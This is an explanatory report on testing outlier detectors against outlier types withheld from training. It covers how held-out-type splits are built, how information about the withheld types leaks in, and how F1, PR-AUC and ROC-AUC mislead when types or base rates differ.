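# Testing outlier detectors on outlier types they were not trained on

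## What outlier detectors do and what makes an outlier type unknown

An outlier detector is a program that scores how far an input departs from normal data and flags inputs that score too high. Banks run them on card payments, companies on network traffic, and factories on product photographs. An outlier, often called an anomaly, is an input that comes from a process other than the normal one, such as a thief using a stolen card, an intruder on a network, or a faulty machine.

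Suppose a factory photographs every metal nut it makes, and its engineers build a detector from a few hundred photographs of good nuts and ten of scratched ones. The detector catches scratches well. Some months later, a worn tool starts to bend nuts, a defect nobody had photographed when the engineers built the detector. They can't tell from its record on scratches whether it will flag the bent nuts. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) tested nearly this situation using MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of manufactured goods in which the defective metal nuts are bent, discoloured, scratched or flipped. In one run, the detectors learned from good nuts plus one or ten scratched ones, and the researchers removed every scratched nut from the test set, leaving only the other three defects to find. An evaluation like this, which withholds some types of outlier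 from training and measures detection on them, is a held-out-type test.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the idea behind most detectors in terms of probability. Normal data follow some distribution with density p⁺(x), and an outlier is a point where that density is low, p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small τ. In practice nobody knows p⁺, so the detector has to estimate it from training data. The outlier score is higher for more abnormal inputs, for example s(x) = −log p(x), where p is the estimated density. Many detectors instead score a substitute for density, such as the distance to the nearest normal examples or the error a neural network makes when it tries to reproduce the input.

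A score only ranks inputs, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. At any threshold, the detector can flag a normal input (a false alarm) or pass an outlier (a miss). The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and recall is the share of outliers it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

A builder can set a detector's false positive rate without having seen an outlier, but its recall depends on where the outliers fall. Suppose a detector scores a single measurement by its distance from 0, and normal values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 5% of normal values lie further than 1.96 from 0, so a threshold of 1.96 gives a false positive rate of 5%. If two types of outlier then appear, both with the same spread as the normal data but one centred on 4 and the other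 on 1, the detector flags about 98% of the first type and about 17% of the second.

The second type also shows how two definitions of an outlier differ. Its members come from a different process, but most of them land where normal data are dense, so they hardly count as outliers by the density definition. Conversely, a point can come from the normal distribution and still be rare enough to count as an outlier by density. If cats are normal, a dog comes from another distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is merely an unlikely cat. Ruff and colleagues, who give this example, group the two together because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. The difference matters when judging a detector, because flagging the dog is a success and flagging the LaPerm is a false alarm.

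### What the detector learns from

The simplest way to train an outlier detector is on normal data alone. Normal data are plentiful and fairly uniform, whereas outliers are rare and can differ from normal data in any direction, so it makes sense to model the normal data and treat every departure as suspect.

Often, though, the detector learns from unlabelled data that nobody has checked, which are mostly normal but include some outliers. The larger the share of outliers, the more the detector learns to treat them as normal. Ruff and colleagues regard this as effectively the same modelling problem as training on normal data, with weaker assumptions about how clean the data are.

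The third regime adds a few labelled outliers. As Ding and colleagues point out, these are often to hand: random quality inspection turns up some defective parts, and radiologists confirm some lesions. The examples help the detector find more of the same. They rarely stand for outliers in general, because anything that is not normal counts as an outlier and ten scratched nuts illustrate only one way of being wrong. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), a study of outliers in graphs, draws the consequence for a detector that has labels from a single class: it can recognise an unseen class only as a departure from normality. (With full labels that represent both sides well, the task becomes ordinary classification.)

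Papers name these regimes inconsistently, so a reader has to check what data each detector was trained on. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) calls training on labelled normal data alone "semi-supervised". Ruff and colleagues call that usage "confusing terminology" and reserve the word for training on a mixture of unlabelled and labelled data. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a paper on radar data, uses "unsupervised" for normal-only training and "semi-supervised" for training on normal data plus a few labelled outliers. Ding and colleagues also call normal-only training "unsupervised", but they describe training with a few labelled outliers as "supervised (or semi-supervised)". *IMPACT* (2026), a paper on time series, lists the detector DSAD as supervised, although its inventors published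 it as semi-supervised.

To avoid the clash, this report uses two plainer terms. A normal-only detector learns from normal data without labelled outliers, while a label-using detector learns from normal or unlabelled data plus some labelled outliers.

### Two meanings of "type"

An outlier type is a group of outliers that share a cause or a form. Researchers use both senses, often without specifying which.

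In the first sense, a type is a kind of defect or attack that people who know the process have named. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, scanned washers, pins, screws and nuts from working production lines and sorted the defects into convex, concave, scratch, scar and deformation. They used some of these types in training and the rest only in the test.

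The second sense is geometric and ignores causes. Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, defines types purely from properties of the data, such as whether the values are numbers or categories and whether the oddity lies in one variable or in the relation between several. The scheme yields 3 broad groups, 9 basic types and 63 subtypes. Most experiments make do with far fewer. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, a large comparison of detectors on tables of data, use four:

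- Local outliers lie close to the normal data but deviate from their immediate neighbourhood.
- Global outliers differ more strongly from normal data and scatter over its whole range and slightly beyond.
- Dependency outliers have ordinary values in each variable but break the relation between variables, like an adult who is 190 cm tall and weighs 45 kg.
- Clustered outliers resemble one another and sit together, away from the normal data.

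The geometry matters because each detector has a built-in definition of abnormality. One old method, the local outlier factor, compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. Han and colleagues found that, of the detectors that don't use labels, it was the best on local outliers but poor on clustered ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since each point in a tight cluster has others close by and so doesn't look isolated.

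Some divisions fall between the two senses. Researchers on factory inspection separate structural defects from logical ones. *UniSLAD* (2026) describes scratches, dents and contamination as structural defects, and a missing or misplaced object as a logical defect. This distinction is partly about form (a damaged surface or a broken rule) and partly about cause.

An outlier's cause does not reliably predict its geometry. Scratches from one machine can range from faint marks that barely differ from normal texture to gouges far outside it, while a tool that always makes the same bend will produce a cluster. Defects with different names may also have similar values for the features a detector computes. So when an evaluator trains on "scratches" and withholds "dents", we can't judge from the names alone how different the dents are from the outliers the detector has seen.

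### Unknown to the detector and unknown to everyone

An outlier type is known if the detector or its builders had examples of it during training or tuning, and unknown otherwise. For example, if an engineer adjusts a detector's settings until it flags a set of bent nuts, bending is a known type even if the training set contains no bent nuts.

Ding and colleagues define C as the set of all possible outlier classes and S as the part of C that the training examples cover. The detector should give higher scores to outliers from any class in C, whether or not it is in S, than to normal inputs. But nobody can list all the classes in C. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about classes in general, adding that there may be infinitely many.

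*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) divides classes more finely, into four categories based on Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns. An "unknown known" class has no training samples but has side-information, such as a description of its attributes. Bent nuts would belong in this category if the engineers had no photograph of one but had read a maintenance report about them. Bending would still be an unknown type under the definition above, because there are no examples, but the report could help a builder draw artificial ones.

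The last of the four categories is the "unknown unknown" class, about which the model has no information during training. The term overstates what a test can show, because researchers have to choose the test classes and so already know them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which a model is trained on the first six digits and the other four are treated as unknown. The digit nine then counts as an unknown unknown, although it is unknown only to the model.

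In every held-out-type test, the evaluator needs labelled examples of a type to measure recall on it, so somebody must already have noticed the type, collected enough cases and named it. Liang and colleagues had people mark and review the defective regions by hand. A defect that no inspector has yet recognised cannot appear in such a test as an outlier; if it is in the data at all, it is probably labelled as normal. A held-out-type test therefore gives direct evidence about types that are unknown to the detector. It gives evidence about types that are unknown to everyone only if those resemble the types people have already found, and the test cannot check whether they do.

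### Neighbouring tasks

Tests in two other fields, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, look much like those in outlier detection. An outlier detector only has to tell whether an input is normal, not which kind of normal input it is. In open-set recognition, a classifier has to name the class of any input that belongs to a class it learned and reject all other inputs. In OOD detection, a model that already has a task, usually classification, has to reject inputs from a distribution other than the one it was trained on, without getting worse at that task.

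In practice, researchers do not always keep these categories separate. Yang and colleagues reserve "outlier detection" for picking the odd items out of a dataset given all at once, and use "anomaly detection" for the task described here. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that people use the names interchangeably. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, judged that the boundary between open-set recognition and OOD detection had effectively disappeared in work with models that link images and text.

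Even so, a result from one field does not automatically hold in another. A common OOD test trains a model on small pictures of animals and vehicles, then checks whether it rejects photographs of house numbers. The model has class labels for its normal data, which an ordinary outlier detector lacks. The house numbers also differ from the training data in almost every way, whereas an outlier such as a bent nut still closely resembles the normal nuts.

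### What an average over all outliers hides

Suppose the nut factory assembles a test set of 1,000 defective nuts, 900 scratched and 100 bent. The detector flags 882 of the scratched nuts and none of the bent ones, so its recall is 88%. A detector that caught 88% of each type would have the same recall, so recall alone doesn't distinguish them. Measures that use the whole ranking of scores instead of a fixed threshold also pool the types unless the evaluator separates them.

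Han and colleagues note that public datasets for outlier detection tend to mix several types of outlier, which makes it hard to see what a given detector is good at. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), which is about finding suspicious entries in company accounts, finds that when benchmarks do study types, they put only one in each dataset. Those benchmarks don't measure which types a fixed list of flagged cases contains when several occur together, as they would in a real ledger.

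Separate figures for each outlier type can expose a detector's weaknesses, as they did in factory inspection. Detectors had been doing very well on MVTec AD, where most defects are structural. The newer MVTec LOCO dataset also contains logical defects and labels them separately. According to *PUAD* (2024), this dataset revealed that conventional models were good at detecting structural defects but weak on logical ones.

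The average also depends on the mix of outlier types, which in a test is whatever the evaluator managed to collect. If the tool at the nut factory keeps wearing until half of all defective nuts are bent, the same detector's recall drops from 88% to 49%.

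## How outliers are divided into known and unknown types

A held-out-type test separates outlier types that an average score would combine. To build one, the evaluator makes several choices that can each change how unknown the "unknown" types really are. The metal nut category of MVTec AD is a convenient example. It has 220 good nuts for training, and 22 good and 93 defective nuts for testing. The four types of defect (bent, discoloured, flipped and scratched) are about equally common.

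### Building a test step by step

With scratches as the known type, the procedure of Ding and colleagues has roughly these steps:

1. List the types. The evaluator takes over the four names from the makers of the collection.
2. Choose which types are known, here only scratches.
3. Draw the labelled examples. The training folder holds only good nuts, so the ten scratched ones have to come from the test folder. For a run with a single example, Ding and colleagues picked one of the same ten, so that both runs shared a test set.
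4. Decide what enters the unlabelled pool. The nut test has no such pool. In tests on network traffic, the pool usually contains some outliers, and the evaluator has to decide which types they belong to.
5. Choose validation data, the examples on which a builder compares settings or decides when to stop training. Only normal data and known types belong here.
6. Compose the test set. The evaluator removes all the scratched nuts, including those left over from step 3, which leaves 22 good nuts and about 70 defective ones.
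7. Rotate. The evaluator repeats the whole procedure with bent, discoloured and flipped nuts as the known type in turn.

Evaluators differ most in how they build the test set. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, for example, treats each class of outlier in turn as the known one, using 50 examples from it for training and 30 for validation. The rest of that class stays in the test set with the unknown classes. This resembles real use, where known and unknown types arrive together, but a single score for the whole test set is a poor measure of how well a detector finds the unknown types.

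### The general and hard settings

Ding and colleagues call the procedure above the "hard setting". They also define a "general setting", in which the evaluator draws the one or ten examples at random from all the defective items and removes only those from the test set. This setting imitates a factory where staff have some defective parts but don't know how many types of defect the parts represent.

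The general setting often contains no unknown type. With four equally common types, ten random examples include all four about 80% of the time. Five of the datasets that Ding and colleagues used have only one type of outlier, so a single example leaves no type unknown. AITEX, a collection of fabric photographs, has twelve types, so ten examples must miss at least two. An average over all these datasets therefore combines tests with no unknown types and tests with several.

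The general setting can also place parts of the same defect in both the training and test data. In *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, Pang, Ding and colleagues (2021) cut AITEX's long photographs into square patches, which turned 105 defective photographs into 183 defective patches. A random draw can put one patch of a defect in the training data and the neighbouring patch in the test data. The hard setting prevents this by removing the whole type.

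Both settings remain in use. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results under each, on many of the same image datasets. But papers that use the same names for the settings don't always run the same test. *IMPACT* adopts the two settings for time series with ten labelled outliers per class, whereas Ding and colleagues used ten in total. Ten per class in the general setting would make every type known. In the work of Liang and colleagues, the caption to one set of results refers to training on two or four known classes, but the column headings refer to two or four samples per class, which would be a quite different experiment.

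### Why the splits differ in difficulty

A dataset with k outlier types gives k splits under the hard setting, one for each choice of known type. The splits vary in difficulty, even for a detector that ignores labelled outliers. Ding and colleagues tested one such detector, KDAD, which learns only from normal images. They measured its performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

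| Known type, absent from the test | Types left in the test | ROC-AUC of KDAD |
|---|---|---|
| Bent | Discoloured, flipped, scratched | 0.798 |
| Discoloured | Bent, flipped, scratched | 0.754 |
| Flipped | Bent, discoloured, scratched | 0.646 |
| Scratched | Bent, discoloured, flipped | 0.737 |

KDAD uses no labelled defects in training, so the choice of known type cannot affect its training. Apart from small variations between runs, its scores differ only because each test set leaves out a different type.

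It is possible to work backwards to a rough score for each type. ROC-AUC over several types is the average of their separate values, weighted by the number of outliers in each. If the four types are equally common, every row of the table is the plain average of three values. Each type appears in three of the four rows, so the rows add up to the sum of the four separate values, which is 2.935. The value for a type is then 2.935 minus three times the score in the row where that type is missing:

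- flipped: 2.935 − 3 × 0.646 ≈ 1.00
- scratched: 2.935 − 3 × 0.737 ≈ 0.72
- discoloured: 2.935 − 3 × 0.754 ≈ 0.67
- bent: 2.935 − 3 × 0.798 ≈ 0.54

KDAD detects flipped nuts, the easiest type, almost perfectly, but does little better than chance on bent ones, the hardest. Each split leaves the type it is named after out of the test, so the "flipped" split looks hard and the "bent" split looks easy.

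This makes it harder to say which known type is the most useful to train on. If a label-using detector scores higher after training on bent nuts than after training on flipped ones, it may have learned more from the bent nuts, or the test may have been easier. Running a normal-only detector on the same splits, as Ding and colleagues did, helps to tell these two explanations apart, although a test that is easy for one detector may be hard for another.

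When types differ in size, the largest dominates most of the splits. Hyper-Kvasir, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract, has 757 outliers of four types: 403 images of mild oesophagitis (an inflamed gullet), 260 of more severe oesophagitis, and 94 of two variants of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the gullet's lining. If an evaluator trains a detector on either variant of Barrett's, about 93% of the outliers in the test are oesophagitis, so a complete failure on the other variant would barely lower the score.

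### Training on one type or on all but one

Instead of training on one outlier type, one can train on all but one. For the nuts, the detector would learn from scratched, discoloured and flipped examples and be tested only on bent ones. There are again four splits, but each gives a score for a single unknown type. KDAD's results would range from about 0.54 to 1.00, three times the spread in the table, because each test would have no other types to even out the score.

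Leaving one outlier type out of training is closer to the situation of a factory that has run for years, which has examples of most of its defects but needs to catch new ones. A new production line may have seen only one kind of defect, and training on a single type shows how well a detector can find other types in that case. A detector that uses labels usually has a better chance of finding an unseen type when it has trained on several types, since any one of them may resemble the unseen one.

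Three sets of experiments show how much designs can vary. Pang, Ding and colleagues tested DevNet, a detector that uses labels to learn to score outliers far above normal images. They trained it on one outlier type at a time, and using each type in turn gave them 30 derived datasets from six image datasets. In AITEX and in Mastcam, a set of photographs of Mars, they dropped types with only one to five images because those were too few to train on. This is reasonable, but it removes the rarest types, which are arguably the closest in the data to outliers nobody expected.

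In *Deep Weakly-supervised Anomaly Detection*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019) covered both designs and the cases in between. They tested a detector now known as PReNet on UNSW-NB15, a network traffic dataset, using four types of attack: denial of service, reconnaissance, fuzzers (which bombard a system with random input) and backdoors. They held out each type in turn and trained on every combination of the other three. Three types form seven combinations, so there were 4 × 7 = 28 datasets, of which 12 had one known type, 12 had two and 4 had three.

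The number of labelled outliers stayed at 60 throughout, so adding a known type did not add examples. It may not have added much variety either. The data contain about 16,400 denial-of-service records and 2,300 backdoor records, so a simple random draw of 60 from the two together would give roughly 53 denial-of-service and 7 backdoor records.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Normal Prototypes Learning for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection*, used a simpler design on the same collection. They put one type of attack in the training and validation sets and another only in the test set. The four types make 12 ordered pairs, which show directly how well training on one type helps a detector find another. But they labelled 1% of the training outliers instead of a fixed number, so a detector trained on denial of service had about seven times as many labelled examples as one trained on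 backdoors. A difference between their results could come from the type of attack or from the number of examples.

The two network studies also cover different sets of attacks. Dong and colleagues replaced fuzzers with a type called "analysis". Fuzzers appeared in all five of the splits that Pang, Shen and colleagues found hardest, as the held-out type in four and as the only known type in one. The two studies' average scores are therefore not comparable, although both are for "unseen attacks in UNSW-NB15".

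### How an unknown type leaks in

An evaluator can withhold every label for a type and still let the detector or its builders learn from examples of it.

Held-out outlier types can enter the training data most directly through the unlabelled pool. In the PReNet experiments, 2% of the pool, or about 1,500 records, were outliers. Pang, Shen and colleagues do not specify which types these were when describing the tests on unknown attacks. If they included the held-out type, the detectors may have trained on hundreds of examples of it, compared with 60 labelled examples of the known types.

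Such a leak can make the test result too low or too high. A detector that treats the whole pool as normal learns to give the held-out type low scores, so the test understates how well it would perform with a clean pool. Other detectors use pseudo-labelling, which means they search the pool for likely outliers and train on the ones they find. This can turn the held-out type into a known one even though nobody labelled it.

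In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, the unlabelled pool is the test set with its labels hidden. This is standard practice for outliers in graphs, where a bank, for example, may want to score accounts it already has. All the detectors get the same access, so the comparison is fair. Removing pseudo-labelling from OUTPOST, a detector built for the study, lowered its ROC-AUC by 0.038 to 0.065 on three graphs with unseen classes. Some of the benefit of pseudo-labelling may have come from outliers of the known class, which are also in the pool. These tests can't measure how a detector would handle a type that first appears after training. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the unseen type out of training altogether.

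Information about the unknown types can also leak in through tuning, which is harder to notice. A neural network is trained over many rounds, called epochs, and its score on unknown types can rise and fall between them. According to *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, published results on graphs typically come from the epoch that scored best on the test set. Users could not choose that epoch because identifying it requires labels for the unknown types. The study scored every run twice, once at that epoch and once at the epoch that did best on validation data from the known class alone.

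Choosing the epoch on the test set raised OUTPOST's ROC-AUC by 0.045 to 0.080 on three small graphs whose "outliers" are relabeled minority classes. This increase was larger than most of the differences between detectors. On one of these graphs, the detector DEMO ranked first of three with 0.888 when the epoch was chosen on the test set, but last with 0.774 when it was chosen on the validation data. The gaps between detectors were small compared with the variation between runs, so DEMO's drop of more than 0.1 is more informative than its change in rank.

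On three graphs with real fraud, the gain was only 0.002 to 0.014. The study relates the difference to how the benchmarks were made. A simpler explanation may be that the fraud graphs have no unseen class, so the validation outliers resemble the test outliers and lead to a similar choice of epoch.

The same problem arises with any setting that a builder adjusts. Pang, Shen and colleagues tried eight values of a setting for one of PReNet's competitors and reported the best result. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they presumably chose the value using the test data, a leak that favoured the competitor.

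Ding and colleagues appear to have chosen part of their detector, DRA, partly by its results on the test's outlier types. DRA trains on pseudo-outliers, which are artificial or borrowed outliers. They compared five sources of pseudo-outliers on four datasets under the hard setting, where every outlier in the test is of an unknown type. The source they adopted was the best on all four datasets, and they refer to this comparison when they state their choice. They also give a reason that doesn't depend on the scores: altered photographs of healthy tissue make poor imitations of lesions.

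Information about the unknown types is harder to exclude when a detector uses pretrained features. DRA starts from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday things. ImageNet probably contains few bent nuts, so for factory defects the network mostly contributes general features for edges, textures and shapes. The problem is more serious when the outliers are themselves everyday things. If cats are normal and trucks are the unknown type, the network has already learned to recognise trucks from labelled examples.

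Ding and colleagues checked for overlap in one place, where they borrowed images from other datasets as pseudo-outliers and removed any classes that also occurred in the data under test. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of pretrained features changes the ranking of detectors, so they gave all detectors the same features for each kind of data. This makes the comparison fairer, but an outlier type that the features already cover is still not unknown. A company that uses the same pretrained network will benefit from that coverage too, but its detector may not perform as well on outliers unlike anything in the pretraining data.

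Finally, class labels can put nearly identical outliers into different types. In Hyper-Kvasir, the two variants of Barrett's oesophagus count as different types, as do the milder and more severe forms of oesophagitis. If a detector trained on severe cases finds mild ones, it has generalised across severity, which is useful but much easier than finding a new disease.

ELPV, a set of solar cell images, has two "defect classes", monocrystalline and polycrystalline, which are kinds of solar cell rather than kinds of defect. Withholding one class from training tests whether a detector can find defects on a different material, but the defects themselves may be of the same sort. A table that lists only "seen" and "unseen" classes doesn't show this, so readers need to find out what the labels mean.

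### Video benchmarks with fixed types

Video researchers have adopted the same division. *Deep Learning for Video Anomaly Detection*, a review by Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), defines an "open-set supervised" task that divides abnormal events into base categories, which have examples in training, and novel categories, which have none. A test video may show an event from either group.

Some benchmarks already divide outliers into known and unknown types. UBnormal, released in 2022, has one set of abnormal event types in its training videos and a different set in its test videos. Its scenes are computer-generated, so its makers could stage any events they wanted, though generated outliers can have artefacts.

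A fixed division makes results easy to compare, because everyone trains and tests on the same types. But as with the metal nuts, a score can depend heavily on which types are in the test, and without rotation nobody can tell whether a detector would do as well under another division. The test types also become less unknown with use. Once a benchmark has been public for several years, researchers have read which events earlier detectors missed and designed new detectors with those failures in mind, even if the new detectors never trained on those events.

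## What F1, PR-AUC and ROC-AUC show when types are separated

Most papers summarize a detector's scores with one or more of F1, PR-AUC and ROC-AUC. When an evaluator computes these separately for known and unknown outlier types, F1 and PR-AUC can differ between two types that the detector handles equally well, because both metrics depend on how many outliers of each type the test set contains.

### The formulas

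At a given threshold, let TP be the number of outliers the detector flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of normal inputs it flags and TN the number it passes. Then:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

F1 leaves out TN, the normal inputs that the detector correctly passes. It also weights precision and recall equally, but Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) point out in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* that people who use outlier detectors usually care more about one of the two.

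The effect of the base rate is easier to see in another form. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and ρ for the number of outliers per normal input, so that a base rate of 1% means ρ = 1/99. Dividing through gives:

- precision = r / (r + f/ρ)
- F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f/ρ)

The detector and its threshold determine r and f, whereas ρ depends only on what the evaluator put in the test set. As outliers get rarer, f/ρ grows, so precision and F1 fall.

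ROC-AUC and PR-AUC summarize performance across all thresholds rather than at one. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting half. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Researchers usually compute it as average precision, setting the threshold at each outlier's score in turn and averaging the resulting precisions.

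Neither PR-AUC nor ROC-AUC shows how the detector performs at the threshold someone will use. Suppose every outlier scores higher than 95% of normal inputs but lower than the remaining 5%. ROC-AUC is then 0.95, but the detector catches no outliers at a false positive rate of 1%.

### One detector, several values of F1

Suppose a test set has 9,900 normal inputs, 80 outliers of a known type and 20 of an unknown type. At a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 99 normal inputs, 76 outliers of the known type (95%) and 2 of the unknown type (10%).

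| Outliers counted | Base rate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1.0% | 78% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| The 80 known | 0.8% | 95% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| The 20 unknown | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| The 20 unknown, had recall been 95% | 0.2% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The pooled F1 of 0.56 is close to the known-only value of 0.60 and does little to show that the detector misses nine in ten outliers of the unknown type. Results on the 20 unknown outliers could move pooled F1 only from 0.55, if the detector missed them all, to 0.65, if it caught them all.

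Separating the types exposes the failure, but only part of the drop in F1 from 0.60 to 0.03 reflects worse detection of the unknown type. The last row shows that a detector with 95% recall on both types would still score only 0.28 on the unknown type. This is because all 99 false alarms count against each type, and the unknown type has only 20 outliers. Even perfect recall would give an F1 of only 0.29.

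So F1 on a known subset and F1 on an unknown subset are comparable only if the subsets have the same base rate. With a base rate of 1% for both, the formula above gives an F1 of 0.65 on the known type and 0.10 on the unknown type, and this gap comes only from the difference in recall.

### Why ROC-AUC can be split by type and PR-AUC cannot

Suppose a share w₁ of the outliers belongs to type 1, a share w₂ to type 2, and so on. A randomly drawn outlier belongs to type k with probability wₖ, so the probability that it scores higher than a random normal input is

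ROC-AUC = w₁ × ROC-AUC₁ + w₂ × ROC-AUC₂ + …

This rule made it possible to work out KDAD's score for each kind of defective nut. In the example with 80 known and 20 unknown outliers, suppose ROC-AUC is 0.99 on the known type and 0.50 on the unknown one. The pooled value is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.50 ≈ 0.89. Many readers would take 0.89 as the score of a good detector with room for improvement, although this detector ranks the unknown type no better than chance. The rule at least lets an evaluator recover the separate values, which do not change with the number of outliers of each type, apart from sampling noise.

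PR-AUC doesn't behave like this, and a small example shows why. A detector ranks ten normal inputs and two outliers, one of type A and one of type B. The type A outlier comes first, then one normal input, then the type B outlier, then the other nine normal inputs.

With only A in the test, PR-AUC is 1. With only B, the threshold at B's score flags one normal input and one outlier, so PR-AUC is 0.5. The average of the two is 0.75. With both in the test, the same threshold flags two outliers and one normal input, so adding A raises the precision at B's score from 1/2 to 2/3, even though B's position among the normal inputs is unchanged. Pooled PR-AUC is therefore (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. ROC-AUC in this example is 1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the pooled value of 0.95 is equal to their average.

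Pooled PR-AUC is at least as high as the weighted average of the separate values, and usually higher, because adding outliers of other types can only increase TP at any threshold and leaves FP unchanged. Easy types therefore make hard ones appear easier to detect than they are.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive formulas that put the two measures side by side. With t running over the scores of the outliers, and π for the base rate:

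- ROC-AUC = 1 − average of [false positive rate at t]
- PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [false positive rate at t / share of all inputs that score above t]

In the first formula, each outlier contributes a term that depends only on itself and the normal inputs. In the second, the denominator includes the outliers of every other type. This denominator is small when t is high, which gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. As a result, McDermott and colleagues prove, swapping an outlier with the normal input just above it raises ROC-AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises PR-AUC more if the swap happens higher up.

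PR-AUC's extra weight on the top of the ranking matters for unknown types because a detector will often give them lower scores than the types it trained on. A builder who tunes for PR-AUC then gains more from improving the scores of known types than from raising those of unknown ones. In a simulation, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the scores of two groups slightly and kept whichever version had the highest PR-AUC. Detection improved in the group with 5% positive cases, while ROC-AUC fell in the group with 1%. The simulation isn't an exact model of a held-out-type test, because each group had its own negative cases whereas outlier types share one set of normal inputs, but the extra weight applies in both.

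PR-AUC also has no fixed chance level, whereas chance for ROC-AUC is always 0.5. A detector that scores at random flags the same share of outliers as of normal inputs, so on average its precision at every threshold, and therefore its PR-AUC, equals the base rate of outliers. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists the base rates of common test sets, which range from 0.19% in UCR, an archive of time series, to 90% in the usual test on CIFAR-10, where one class of photographs is normal and the other nine are outliers. A PR-AUC of 0.90 would be far above chance on UCR but no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

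Splitting one dataset by type can cause a similar shift. If an evaluator uses ten of the roughly 23 scratched nuts in MVTec AD for training, about 13 remain for the test, along with 22 good nuts and about 70 nuts with other defects. Chance-level PR-AUC is then about 0.37 for the known type and 0.76 for the unknown types together. The unknown types have the higher base rate here, the reverse of the earlier example, so a detector that learned nothing would appear to generalise very well.

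### Raising F1 without improving the detector

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed how much F1 can change when only the test procedure changes. They used a one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) with its default settings. This is an older normal-only detector that draws a boundary around most of the training data. One of their three datasets was KDD Cup network traffic, in which researchers by convention treat the ordinary connections, about 20% of the data, as the outliers.

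In their first procedure, the textbook one, they set aside 20% of the data for testing, removed the outliers from the rest, and trained on what remained. They chose the threshold so that the number of inputs flagged in the training portion matched the number of outliers originally there. In the second, they added the outliers removed from the training portion to the test set and chose the threshold on the test set. The third was the same but reserved only 5% of the data for testing, which left fewer normal test inputs but the same number of outliers. Finally, they picked whichever threshold gave the best F1 on the test set. The base rates below follow from the share of outliers in the dataset.

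| Procedure on KDD Cup | Base rate in test | F1 | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 20% test set | 20% | 0.102 | 0.299 | 0.736 |
| Training outliers moved to test set | 55% | 0.762 | 0.653 | 0.735 |
| Same, with 5% for testing | 83% | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.735 |
| Same, with best threshold for F1 | 83% | 0.971 | 0.873 | 0.737 |

F1 rises from 0.10 to 0.97 while ROC-AUC hardly changes. Under the third procedure, a detector that flagged inputs at random would have an F1 and a PR-AUC of about 0.83, so scores of 0.940 and 0.872 are much closer to chance than they look. The other two datasets, both of medical records, show the same pattern with smaller increases. On the thyroid data, for example, F1 rises from 0.446 to 0.803.

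Fourure and colleagues also explain why F1 rises with the share of outliers in the test set. With a fixed threshold, adding outliers raises precision and leaves expected recall unchanged, so F1 goes up. If the evaluator instead sets the threshold to flag as many inputs as there are outliers in the test set, adding outliers lowers the threshold, so recall rises too. Under this rule, the number of false alarms always equals the number of misses, so precision, recall and F1 are identical. When all three match in a results table, it is a sign that the evaluator used the test set's base rate to set the threshold.

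These effects can reverse which data seem harder. KDD Cup had the lowest F1 of the three datasets under the first procedure and the highest under the others. An evaluator who compared two outlier types by F1 might likewise conclude that the rarer one was harder to detect, when its F1 was lower only because it was rarer.

Fourure and colleagues recommend keeping all the outliers for the test set and reporting only ROC-AUC. Keeping the outliers for testing suits normal-only detectors, which don't train on outliers, and makes the results less noisy. Reporting only ROC-AUC solves the problem of base rates, but ROC-AUC doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. A network operator can't tell from an unchanged ROC-AUC of 0.74 how many attacks the detector would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

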